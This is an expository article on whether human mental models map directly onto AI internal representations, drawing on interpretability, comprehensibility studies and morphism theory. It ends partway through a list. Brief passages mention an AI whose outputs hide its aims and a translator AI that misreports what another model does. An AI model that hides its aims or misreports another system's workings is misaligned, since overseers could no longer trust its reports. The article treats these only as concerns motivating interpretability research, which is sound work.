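# Comprehensible AI and whether human mental models map directly onto machine representations

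## Mental models and machine representations

Research on comprehensible AI aims to build systems that the people responsible for them can understand. One proposal is that a person understands a system when its internal states match the concepts in that person's mental model one for one. For example, an operator in charge of an automatic controller that fills a water tank might think "the tank is nearly full" and "the valve is open". Under this proposal, the controller is comprehensible if it has a separate, identifiable internal state for each of these concepts and for every other concept in the operator's mental model.

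Experiments can partly answer whether a controller contains a representation that matches a human mental model. The answer also depends on what "mental model" and "representation" mean, and neither term has a settled definition.

### What a mental model is

The idea of mental models goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who started from the human ability to predict in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train without building it first. The engineer translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to further symbols, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik proposed that the brain similarly carries a "small-scale model" of the world and tries out actions on it before taking them.

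For Craik, something is a model if it shares the "relation-structure" of its object, so that it works in the same way in whatever respects matter at the moment. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum closely follows the height of the tide. Craik also made two points that bear on the mapping claim. A model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object, and a symbol, a machine setting or a neural pattern is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct kinds of thing.

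Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, developed a separate theory of how people understand and reason. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik's models only had to reproduce the inputs and outputs of what they simulated, whereas Johnson-Laird's are "iconic", meaning that their structure matches that of the situation as far as possible. This slightly understates Craik's view, since he also wanted the model to work like its object. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives a small example. Someone hears that A is left of B and that B is right of C, and builds the row A, C, B, in which the letters are in the same order as the things they represent. The row C, A, B fits the two sentences equally well, so another listener can build a different model.

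If a mental model only has to predict correctly, its parts don't constrain what the machine's parts should be. A part-by-part match makes sense only if the operator's model has parts with separate functions.

The term "mental model" moved from psychology into human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The usual definition there, given in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), is long-term knowledge that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a user with a good model of an AI system can interpret what the system does, simulate it mentally and tell where it will stop working. People's actual models often fall well short of that, as the cognitive scientist Donald Norman documented in the 1980s. Usage has also grown loose. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) complain in *[MM/AI]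 Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers use the term interchangeably with "folk theories" and "sensemaking". For the claim that mental models map directly onto machine representations, the relevant sense is a person's internal picture of how something works, which the person uses to predict and explain it.

### A model of the task and a model of the machine

The operator has one mental model of the tank and another of its controller. In the tank model, water comes in through the valve, the level rises, and past a certain point the tank overflows. In the controller model, the controller reads a float sensor and shuts the valve at 90%. Either model can be right while the other is wrong. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from programming, in which a user believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what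 to leave out. The user may understand the project well and still send sensitive data to an outside company because they are wrong about what the agent can read.

Research on human-aware AI, meaning systems that take people's mental models into account, uses a notation to distinguish human and machine models. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) uses $M^R$ for the robot's own model of its goals and capabilities and $M^R_h$ for the human's model of them. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) adds $M^*$ for the task itself, along with each side's model of the task. The superscript indicates what the model describes and the subscript who holds it.

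| Symbol | Holder | Subject | In the tank case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M^*$ | nobody | the task as it really is | the actual tank, valve and overflow limit |
| $M^*_h$ | operator | the task | "the tank is nearly full" |
| $M^*_r$ | controller | the task | whatever inside the controller tracks the water |
| $M^R$ | controller | its own actions and goals | open or shut the valve; stay under the limit |
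| $M^R_h$ | operator | the controller | "it shuts the valve at 90%" |

The machine also has a model of the person, $M^H_r$, which *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) calls a "user model" and distinguishes from mental models.

The claim that human mental models map onto machine representations can mean that the operator's concepts of the task match the machine's states about the task ($M^*_h$ against $M^*_r$), or that the operator's picture of the machine matches the machine ($M^R_h$ against $M^R$). The first can hold without the second, as when an operator and a controller both track the water level but the operator is wrong about what the controller does with it. Studies of neural network internals mostly address the first meaning, while user studies mostly address the second. The sections below cover both.

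Kambhampati's main example concerns the second. A robot at a disaster scene and a commander elsewhere start with the same map. The robot finds debris across the shortest path. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, which takes a lot of effort, or it can take a detour and explain. The explanation is the smallest change to $M^R_h$ that makes the detour look sensible, which here is just adding the debris. Sending all of $M^R$ would also work, but it would take a lot of communication and be hard for a person to take in. The commander can therefore make sense of the detour while the two models still differ in other places, which counts against the view that understanding needs a complete match.

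The method works because, in much of this research, both models are written in the same formal language, as lists of actions with preconditions and effects, so they can be compared item by item. A neural network does not come with such a list to compare.

### What a machine has inside

A machine representation is a state or structure inside a system that carries information the system uses. These are easy to find in older AI programs because programmers put them there. A rule-based tank controller might contain the line "if level is above 90, close valve", where "level" is a symbol, a named item that the program stores and looks up. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could show users the rules behind its advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such programs with modern language models, which compute in a highly nonlinear way and have no explicit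 rule to present.

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron. If a layer has three neurons, its activations specify a point in a three-dimensional space, called the activation space. Layers in large models have thousands of neurons, so their activation spaces have thousands of dimensions. A direction in activation space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions.

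Suppose the tank controller is a tiny network, and its activations at some moment are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5). Suppose also that training has left it with one direction for fullness, (0.6, 0.8, 0), one for the pump running, (0.8, −0.6, 0), and one for the alarm, (0, 0, 1). The activations are then a sum of the three:

$$(2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.5) = 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1\,(0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The fullness reading is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of the fullness direction, which gives 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0. When the pump stops and the water level stays the same, the activations change to (1.2, 1.6, 0.5). The fullness reading is still 2.0, but someone who watched only the first neuron drop from 2.0 to 1.2 might conclude that the tank had drained.

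A feature is a direction that represents some property of the input, as the fullness direction does here. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour related to it. The first neuron in the example is "polysemantic" because it responds to two unrelated things, and it misleads in the way Craik warned about. Symbols, neurons, directions and features could each be the machine's side of a one-to-one match, and "unit" means any of them. In a real network, researchers have to look for the directions, often with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features.

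The search usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space, so that a layer's activations are roughly a weighted sum of features. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every property that a network represents, while the weak form covers only some.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a representation as a sum, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept. Part of the idea's appeal comes from work on word vectors in 2013. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that such results depend heavily on the test. One well-known set of word vectors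 solved 75% of these analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one. They also counted 447 new papers that used the hypothesis by name in 2025, compared with two in 2022. A good share of this literature simply assumes the hypothesis is true.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and can't be captured by a single direction. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since a failure for one property leaves all the others open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

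An experiment that Lee and colleagues describe bears directly on the claim that human mental models map onto machine representations. Researchers trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the network's activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the perspective of the player to move, reached 99%. The network has the same facts about the board as a spectator who thinks in black and white, but the spectator would need to know whose move it is to translate what the linear probes read.

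### Carrying information and using it

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, sets out three findings of increasing strength. The weakest is that a researcher can recover information about location from a model's activations, which is all that a successful probe supports by itself. A stronger finding is that the model uses this information to tell locations apart, and the strongest is that it uses spatial relations to work out routes.

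Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", and find the same three usages across these fields. On the most permissive usage, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or come in a format the system could exploit. The retina's signals, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes much further processing. The strictest usage requires that the system actually use the state, which researchers test mainly by changing the state and observing the downstream effects. Baker and colleagues decline to rank the three usages because they serve different kinds of research.

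An operator needs the strictest standard for a match between a mental model and a machine representation, which is that the machine must use the representation in its decision. If a probe recovered the water level from a controller's activations but the valve ran off a timer, the operator could learn the water level from the probe, but not why the valve moved.

A state's use also explains how it can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of an object. The visual system carries as much information as before, so information alone cannot explain the mistake. Likewise, if the tank's float sensor sticks at the top, the state it produces still accurately records the sensor's position. That state is wrong about the water only because the controller treats it as the water level and keeps the valve shut. An operator who wants to detect a machine's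 mistakes needs states that can be wrong in this way.

However, showing that a system uses a state does not settle what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog's strike at prey, but they still debate what that activity represents. Similarly, an intervention can show that a state affects a network's behavior even when several human labels fit it.

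### Why anyone wants the match

Machines that work in quite different ways can behave identically throughout testing, so an operator who judges a machine only by its behavior may not know how it works. Suppose a water tank fills at the same rate every morning, and its controller has always shut the valve in time. The controller may track the water level, or it may count forty minutes from six o'clock. Both methods would produce the same result on an ordinary morning, but if the water pressure doubled, the timer would shut the valve too late and the tank would overflow. An operator who could find the controller's internal state for "nearly full", and who knew that the valve depended on it, could tell beforehand which method the controller used.

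Barez and colleagues think several tasks require examining a model's internals, including detecting aims that its outputs hide and verifying that it lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But this analysis takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and its results are described in terms of activations and directions, which are unfamiliar to most operators. If the machine's units matched the operator's own concepts one to one, the operator could check the machine's reasoning by reading its state, without a specialist.

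## What makes an AI system comprehensible

The claim that human mental models map directly onto machine representations combines five premises. Four concern whether the match exists: the operator has one definite mental model, its concepts correspond one-to-one with the machine's units, the relations between the concepts also hold between the units, and this correspondence is unique and stable. The fifth is that this match is what makes the machine comprehensible. Whether that is true depends partly on what "comprehensible" means, and researchers have defined it in quite different ways.

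### Definitions that start from the machine

In 1983 the machine learning pioneer Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" for programs that learn general descriptions from examples. It said that the descriptions should resemble, in meaning and structure, those a human expert would produce. This early definition comes close to the claim that human mental models map directly onto machine representations. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) quotes the requirement that the descriptions "bear similarity to human knowledge representations" and notes that Michalski considered it crucial.

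In a program that learns rules, the learned description is also what the machine runs. If a tank controller learns the rule "close the valve when the level is above 90", an engineer can read the same rule that the controller uses to operate the valve. So if the description resembles an expert's, the machine's internal state does too. This falls short of a direct mapping because similarity is looser than a one-to-one match, and because the expert may not be the operator. A controller could satisfy the postulate for a hydraulic engineer but not for the operator on the night shift.

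Researchers mostly replaced the postulate with a preference for short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown people find smaller models more comprehensible.

The AI researcher Donald Michie (1985) described a chess program that took its moves from a table. Its knowledge was comprehensive, but the only available explanation for any move was that it was in the table. The program had no representation of goals, risks or tactical ideas, the terms in which chess masters ask questions and understand answers. Michie thought the program needed a "conceptual interface" through which it and a person could share knowledge as concepts. Such an interface is a weaker requirement than a direct mapping, because it can translate between two quite different internal organisations.

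*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) defines comprehensibility without any requirement on the machine's internals. It calls a system opaque if the user can't see how it turns inputs into outputs. A system is interpretable if the user can study and understand its mathematics, as with a regression model whose weights show how much each input counts. It is comprehensible if it emits symbols, usually words or pictures, that let the user relate the input to the output. For example, a program might classify a photograph as a factory and list the objects it found there. A user who knows what factories contain can see the connection without knowing how the program recognises objects, so the program is both comprehensible and opaque. The paper compares this to a doctor who explains a diagnosis to a patient by pointing to a few high-level signs in the test results,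 but would take a colleague through the technical steps.

This definition requires the user's concepts to match the symbols the system outputs, but it doesn't require those symbols to play any part in the decision. For example, a tank controller that closes the valve on a timer could display "nearly full" each time, and under normal conditions the display would be right. Doran and colleagues raise the related concern that users with different background knowledge can build different explanations from the same symbols. They propose a reasoning engine that combines the symbols with stored knowledge about the subject to produce the explanation itself. This might make explanations more uniform, but if the symbols are the engine's only information about the decision, it can still give a coherent explanation that doesn't match how the machine reached it.

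*A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (2021) reports that researchers do not agree on what transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability mean, and proposes another classification.

### Definitions that test the person

*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, sets out the three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses data to improve its performance on later data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also "communicate its internal updates in explicit symbolic form". The ultra-strong criterion tests the user as well as the machine, because it also requires the communication to be "operationally effective", so that the user understands the update and what follows from it.

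The strong criterion requires symbols, whether or not they express human concepts. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) made the ultra-strong criterion measurable by requiring that people who see what the machine learned do better than people who study only the training data. The criterion does not specify how this improvement comes about.

To measure such improvements, Muggleton and colleagues needed a numerical definition of comprehensibility, and they took the idea from the reading tests that schools give to children. The comprehensibility $C(S,P)$ of a program $P$ for a population $S$ is the mean accuracy with which people from $S$, after briefly studying $P$ and without looking at it again, can use it to classify new cases. For a group of people, it is the average

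$$C(S,P) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} a(s,P)$$

where $a(s,P)$ is the share of new cases that person $s$ gets right. Neither a mental model nor a machine unit appears in the definition.

Their programs are in Prolog, a language that consists of facts and if-then rules. One example has two facts, that John is Mary's father and that Mary is Harry's mother, and three rules:

- X is p1 of Y if X is the father of Y.
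- X is p1 of Y if X is the mother of Y.
- X is p of Y if X is p1 of some Z, and Z is p1 of Y.

Suppose readers are tested on whether John is p of Harry. They can answer correctly without knowing what the symbols mean, because John is p1 of Mary and Mary is p1 of Harry, which under the rules makes John p of Harry. A reader who notices that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent" can answer at once, having matched the machine's symbols to concepts they already had.

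In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues looked at how this kind of matching relates to performance. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken at least one Prolog course. Each studied four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor but called each relation p. They answered seven questions on each program and said what p should be called. The table gives the mean score out of seven, with the number of people in brackets.

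| Program | Correct name for p | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

People who found the right name scored higher on every program, but people with the wrong name still did much better than guessing on the first three. Someone who guessed every time would average about 3 of the 7 questions right, since five were true-or-false and two had four possible answers. Some of the wrong names were close, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, and would give the right answer to many of the questions. Other people may simply have followed the rules. "Ancestor" is harder to work out step by step because its definition refers to itself, and people with the wrong name did no better than guessing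 on it.

It isn't clear that finding the name caused the higher scores. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead have recognised the relation because they had worked through the questions successfully. Asking people to name the relation first did not improve their answers. Programs that used the familiar words "father" and "mother" were easier than programs with meaningless names throughout, which is better evidence that familiar concepts help. Shortening a program helped much less. Adding the symbol p1 cut the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but this raised scores only in the hardest version of the task, and the effect was not statistically significant.

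In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the familiar grandparent problem as an invented chemistry, with the same structure but made-up substances, and called the target concept "exothermic". Of 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the concept from examples. Thirteen of them wrote down a rule, and one got it right. The 21 without a correct rule averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, which is below the guessing rate, probably because "don't know" was an option. They then read the four rules that a learning program called Metagol had produced, and their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

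Unless they saw through the disguise, these students had no concept of "exothermic" in the invented sense before they read the rules, so any match between their thinking and the machine's representation arose because they adopted the machine's description. Under the mapping claim, machine states instead correspond to concepts the operator already holds.

Both experiments used students trained in logic and programs of at most eight rules. Someone who has read Metagol's four rules has read everything the machine learned, but nobody can read a network with billions of parameters this way. The first experiment also departed from the definition because the program appeared again beside the first question.

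### When an explanation makes people worse

Since $C(S,P)$ is a score, an explanation can lower it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

where $C_{ex}$ is people's accuracy after they study examples along with an explanation from the machine, and $C$ is their accuracy after they study the examples alone. An explanation is harmful if $E_{ex}$ is negative.

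Ai and colleagues tested this with noughts and crosses and with a disguised version, the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose between two moves and learned which was right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from rules that a program had learned. This group did significantly better than the people who learned alone when the rules were short and easy to apply, but significantly worse when they were not.

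Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. The first is on how many possible rules a person has to search through while learning. If rules follow $m$ templates, use $p$ predicates (symbols for relations, like p1 above) and have at most $j$ conditions each, the number of possible programs with $n$ rules is

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

Four templates, three predicates and two conditions give 108 possible programs of one rule, 11,664 of two rules and about 1.26 million of three. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a theory does harm once the number of possible programs exceeds what working memory can handle.

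The other limit is on the effort of applying a rule, estimated by counting the symbols a person has to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Finding a single legal move takes 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer and 1 for recognising success. An explanation does not help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the rules of the game.

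Two programs that learned to play noughts and crosses illustrate the second limit. To win in two moves, MIGO looks for a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor prevent MIGO from winning on its next turn. A person following this rule would have to play through the replies mentally. MIPlain looks for a move that leaves it with two "pairs" and the opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. A person can check that by looking at the board. Participants didn't need to have used the concept of a pair before, because Ai and colleagues explained it to them in advance. The concept helped by reducing the number of steps they had to work through.

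A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), connects these limits to Michie's idea of a "human window" and suggests that people struggle with learned models that are complex or offer no abstract description. Both problems can arise even when a rule is true, and an accurate account of how a machine works can leave its reader worse off than no account.

### Explanations that people find convincing

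An operator may also accept an explanation without being able to use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties of a model. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. Suppose a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it without error, so it is highly comprehensible, but it fits nothing people know about the weather.

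Plausibility can vary even among rules that are equally easy to apply. One program learned rules for predicting which cities have a high quality of living. Users gave high ratings to a rule that picked out hosts of the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to one that required at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are compatible with what people know about cities.

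Fürnkranz and colleagues then asked people on a crowdsourcing platform which of two learned rules was more plausible. The rules were about mushrooms, traffic accidents, films or cities, and each pair had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people showed no general preference for the shorter rule, and in two of the four domains people tended to prefer the longer one. Fürnkranz and colleagues link this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of it.

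They had deliberately chosen subjects in which participants could not reliably tell whether a rule was correct. Operators often cannot reliably tell whether a machine's account of itself is correct, either. If a system describes its decisions in familiar terms, as Michalski wanted, the description may appeal to operators partly because the terms are familiar. When an operator says an explanation makes sense, that is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but only a test on new cases can measure comprehension.

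### Predicting algorithms from their behaviour

People in the studies of logic programs could read the rules, but users of most AI systems see only inputs and outputs. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,250 people could predict algorithms' behaviour from examples of it. The 25 algorithms ranked political posts from Twitter/X, and each participant was assigned one. Participants first saw a feed with the algorithm's highest-ranked posts at the top and its lowest-ranked at the bottom. They then practised on pairs of posts with feedback, and finally predicted, without feedback, which post in each new pair would rank higher.

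Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm successfully only if its underlying concept came easily to mind ("available"), formed a single idea ("compact"), and was applied to posts roughly as the person would apply it ("aligned"). Participants predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions with 85% accuracy, compared with 54% for the other twenty, where guessing would give 50%. Even the least predictable of the five reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the other twenty reached 61.6%.

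Computational complexity did not determine whether participants could predict an algorithm. They could predict one that used a deep learning model to rank posts by severe toxicity, and others that used the language model GPT-4o to rate posts for factual presentation or writing quality. They did poorly with an algorithm that just counted first-person pronouns and another that measured commas as a proportion of punctuation, because hardly anyone thought to look for those features.

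The "aligned" condition makes part of the result unsurprising, because a person who has identified a concept will be good at predicting an algorithm that applies it the way a person would. The more informative finding is that people managed to identify the concept. When participants described in their own words how they thought the ranking worked, 61% of those with the five predictable algorithms matched the real objective closely or completely, compared with fewer than 1% of those with the other twenty. The task was also easier than predicting a real feed, because the two posts in each pair were far apart in the ranking. Real feeds usually combine many aims and adapt to each user, and Popowski and colleagues expect many of them to be harder to predict.

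In this study, a person's description "matches" an algorithm if it fits the algorithm's objective. A participant who wrote that toxic posts went to the top was right about the toxicity algorithm, regardless of how its network represented toxicity. The network's activation space might have had one direction for toxicity, several, or none that corresponded to the participant's idea of it.

### Comprehension without a match, and a match without comprehension

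If comprehension is the ability to predict, these people comprehended the toxicity algorithm even though no match is known between their concepts and its units. But people can also predict an algorithm's rankings without understanding it. About 8% of all participants scored 80% or more while describing an objective that had little or nothing to do with the real one. One reached 87% by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm combined likes, retweets and views. Two others were almost always right about the pronoun-counting algorithm by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. These rules worked because of accidental correlations in the collection of posts, and they would probably fail on a different collection.

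Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, offer a way to separate such luck from comprehension. They argue that people care whether someone understands a subject because understanding indicates competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of its relational structure, that is, its connections and dependencies, and this model makes prediction possible. By that standard, the participants who relied on the age of posts did not understand the algorithm, while those who realised that it ranked by toxicity understood at least the dependence that mattered for their task.

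Comprehension requires some correspondence between the person's model and the system. This correspondence can be limited to how the output depends on the input, so the system doesn't need a separate internal unit for each of the person's concepts. In Kambhampati's disaster example, the commander understood the robot's detour after learning about a single pile of debris.

A machine can also have units that match human concepts and still be hard to understand. Ai and colleagues describe early programs that learned decision trees, which are branching series of questions that lead to a verdict, for chess endgames. The questions concerned board attributes that the programmers had carefully chosen, but the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them. Schmid (2024) argues in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that "white-box" models, whose workings are open to inspection,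 are often too complex for anyone to follow the whole process, as large software systems are. Popowski and colleagues also cite evidence that showing people how a model worked can make them worse at predicting its behavior. Concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that pass their decisions through human-named concepts, could also be hard to understand if the concepts are numerous or combine in complicated ways.

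Queloz and Beckmann suggest why large learned systems are likely to be hard to follow. People have to demonstrate their understanding in conversation and pass it on to others, which pushes it towards a few principles that a teacher can state. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't face this pressure and tends towards what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to follow. Even if every unit in such a system had a label that people understood, an operator would still have to follow how thousands of units interact.

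The fifth premise is therefore false as stated, because people can comprehend a system without a one-to-one match and can fail to comprehend one that has it. A weaker, more credible version is that knowing the internal states a decision depends on helps an operator foresee mistakes. Popowski and colleagues note that people often need to understand a system's internals to detect its errors, and that their theory would need extending to cover this. An operator who knew that the tank controller runs off a timer could foresee the overflow, even if nothing else in the controller matched the operator's concepts.

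## What a direct mapping would have to be

A person's mental model can correspond to a system strictly or loosely. In the strictest kind of correspondence, the model and the machine have identical structure. A looser kind allows the model to leave out detail. An even looser kind allows the two to be organised quite differently, as long as something translates between them. The claim that mental models map directly onto machine representations requires the strictest kind.

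### Isomorphism and homomorphism

Mathematicians call a mapping between two domains a morphism if it preserves structure. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann (2024), in *Morphisms (Should Be) Everywhere*, give the rule as

$$\varphi(a \cdot b) = \varphi(a) \star \varphi(b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are items in the first domain, the dot is a way of combining them, and the star is a way of combining items in the second domain. Combining two items and then mapping the result must give the same answer as mapping each item and then combining the results. Logarithms satisfy this rule. In base 10, the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and their sum, 5, is the logarithm of 100 × 1,000.

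A morphism is an isomorphism if it pairs the items one to one and leaves none over on either side. "Homomorphism" is a broader term that also covers mappings that send several items to the same one. In work on mental models, it usually refers to these many-to-one mappings, which drop detail but keep the relations that matter. A street map, for example, leaves out the houses, but a driver who takes the middle road at the fork and then turns left still ends up where the map indicates. Egri-Nagy and Hoffmann use maps to argue against insisting on isomorphism. Gauss proved that no flat map can keep every distance on the curved earth to scale, but people still navigate with flat maps.

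For a machine, the structure to preserve is how one state leads to the next. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, borrow a definition from automata theory. A second machine is a homomorphism of the first if there are mappings $h_1$ for states, $h_2$ for inputs and $h_3$ for outputs such that, for every state $s$ and input $i$,

$$h_1(\delta(s,i)) = \delta'(h_1(s), h_2(i)) \quad \text{and} \quad h_3(\lambda(s,i)) = \lambda'(h_1(s), h_2(i))$$

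The function $\delta$ gives the first machine's next state and $\lambda$ gives its output, and the primed functions do the same for the second machine. In words, corresponding inputs take the machines through corresponding states and produce corresponding outputs. An operator's mental model can take the place of the second machine.

A direct mapping requires more than a list that pairs human concepts with machine units. The relations between the concepts must also match the relations between the units. For example, researchers might find one unit in a tank controller for "nearly full" and another for "valve open" without knowing whether activity in one shuts off the other.

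Conant and Ashby also describe a "black box" version of isomorphism, which ignores internal states and compares only inputs and outputs. The people who learned to predict the toxicity ranking achieved roughly this kind of correspondence. Conant and Ashby admit that so many relations can count as isomorphism that a writer could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions. The claim that mental models map directly onto machine representations has the same weakness unless its proponents specify the mapping and the relations it preserves.

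### What "direct" excludes

Some alignment researchers have proposed AI systems whose basic computations people could read without an intelligent translator. For example, a system might compute on a graph of nodes and links, and a person would check its reasoning by looking at the same graph. The alternative is to have a second AI report what the first one knows. That report could be manipulated to misrepresent what the first AI is doing, and the operator could not tell from the report alone. If all the computation takes place in the graph, any attempt to deceive the operator must also appear there, although someone would still have to recognise it.

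The proposal allows for some reformatting, because the computations are likely to be mathematical and a system that thought only in human language might lose flexibility or precision. Directness is therefore a matter of degree. A table that gives a word for each of nine machine states is a kind of translator, but an operator can check all of it, which nobody can do with a large trained network.

A capable translator can also add content that is missing from the controller's state. If the state records only the water level and the inflow, the translator could calculate when the tank will overflow, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the controller had made that forecast.

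### A machine with nine states

Suppose a machine has nine states, numbered 0 to 8 and arranged in a ring, so that 0 follows 8. The operator calls states 0–2 "low", 3–5 "medium" and 6–8 "high". Whether the operator can predict the machine with only these three concepts depends on how it moves between states. The table shows where the machine goes from each low state.

| Machine state | Operator's concept | If each step adds 3 | If each step adds 1 |
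|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | 3 (medium) | 1 (low) |
| 1 | low | 4 (medium) | 2 (low) |
| 2 | low | 5 (medium) | 3 (medium) |

If each step adds 3, low always leads to medium, medium to high, and high back to low. The operator's model predicts every transition, so the grouping is a homomorphism. The operator can't tell which of the three low states the machine is in, but can still predict the next concept.

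If each step adds 1, the rule "low stays low" is right from states 0 and 1 and wrong from state 2. The rule "low becomes medium" is right only from state 2. An operator who assumed that the machine always stays in its present band would be right for six of the nine states. They would be wrong for the three from which the band changes, so a tank operator with this model would never predict an overflow.

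The operator could fix this by counting the steps since the machine entered the band. But a model that tracks both the band and the count has nine states, one for each state of the machine, so it is isomorphic to the machine. The operator could instead group the states by their remainder when divided by 3, which gives {0, 3, 6}, {1, 4, 7} and {2, 5, 8}. Adding 1 always moves the machine from one of these groups to the next. This is the only division into three groups that predicts every transition, but it is useless to an operator who wants to know whether the level is high.

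A homomorphism can also be exact but give the operator no information. If the operator's only concept is "running", that concept covers all nine states, and the prediction "running stays running" is always true.

With either step size, the mapping from machine states to the operator's concepts is ambiguous in reverse, because "low" fits states 0, 1 and 2. An operator looking for a fault that occurs only in state 1 cannot use the model to tell which of the three states the machine is in.

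### Moray's lattice theory

The psychologist Neville Moray used homomorphisms to describe how operators understand complex systems. In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), he represents an operator's beliefs about causes as a lattice, an ordering in which any two items have a nearest common item above them and another below. Effects rank above their causes, so "the level is rising" ranks above "the valve is open". People can think about the same system in terms of its purposes, mechanics or physical form, and each way of thinking has its own lattice. In Moray's theory, homomorphisms connect these lattices to one another and to an objective description of the system.

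A later chapter by Moray, *Mental Workload, Mental Models, and Supervisory Control* (about 2001), explains what operators gain from this. An operator thinks of a set of flows and pressures as a pump, and of several pumps as a cooling system. Each regrouping leaves fewer things to think about. Many of the variables are also strongly correlated, so an experienced operator can check a few and estimate the rest. When something breaks, the operator has to work back down from "the cooling system has failed" to a particular component. This is harder because each abstract item corresponds to many physical ones, and nothing guarantees that the operator will trace the failure to the right one.

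Moray's 1990 paper gives three sources of error:

- The operator's lattice may connect things differently from the real system. For example, an operator may believe that the pump opens the valve when a sensor triggers both.
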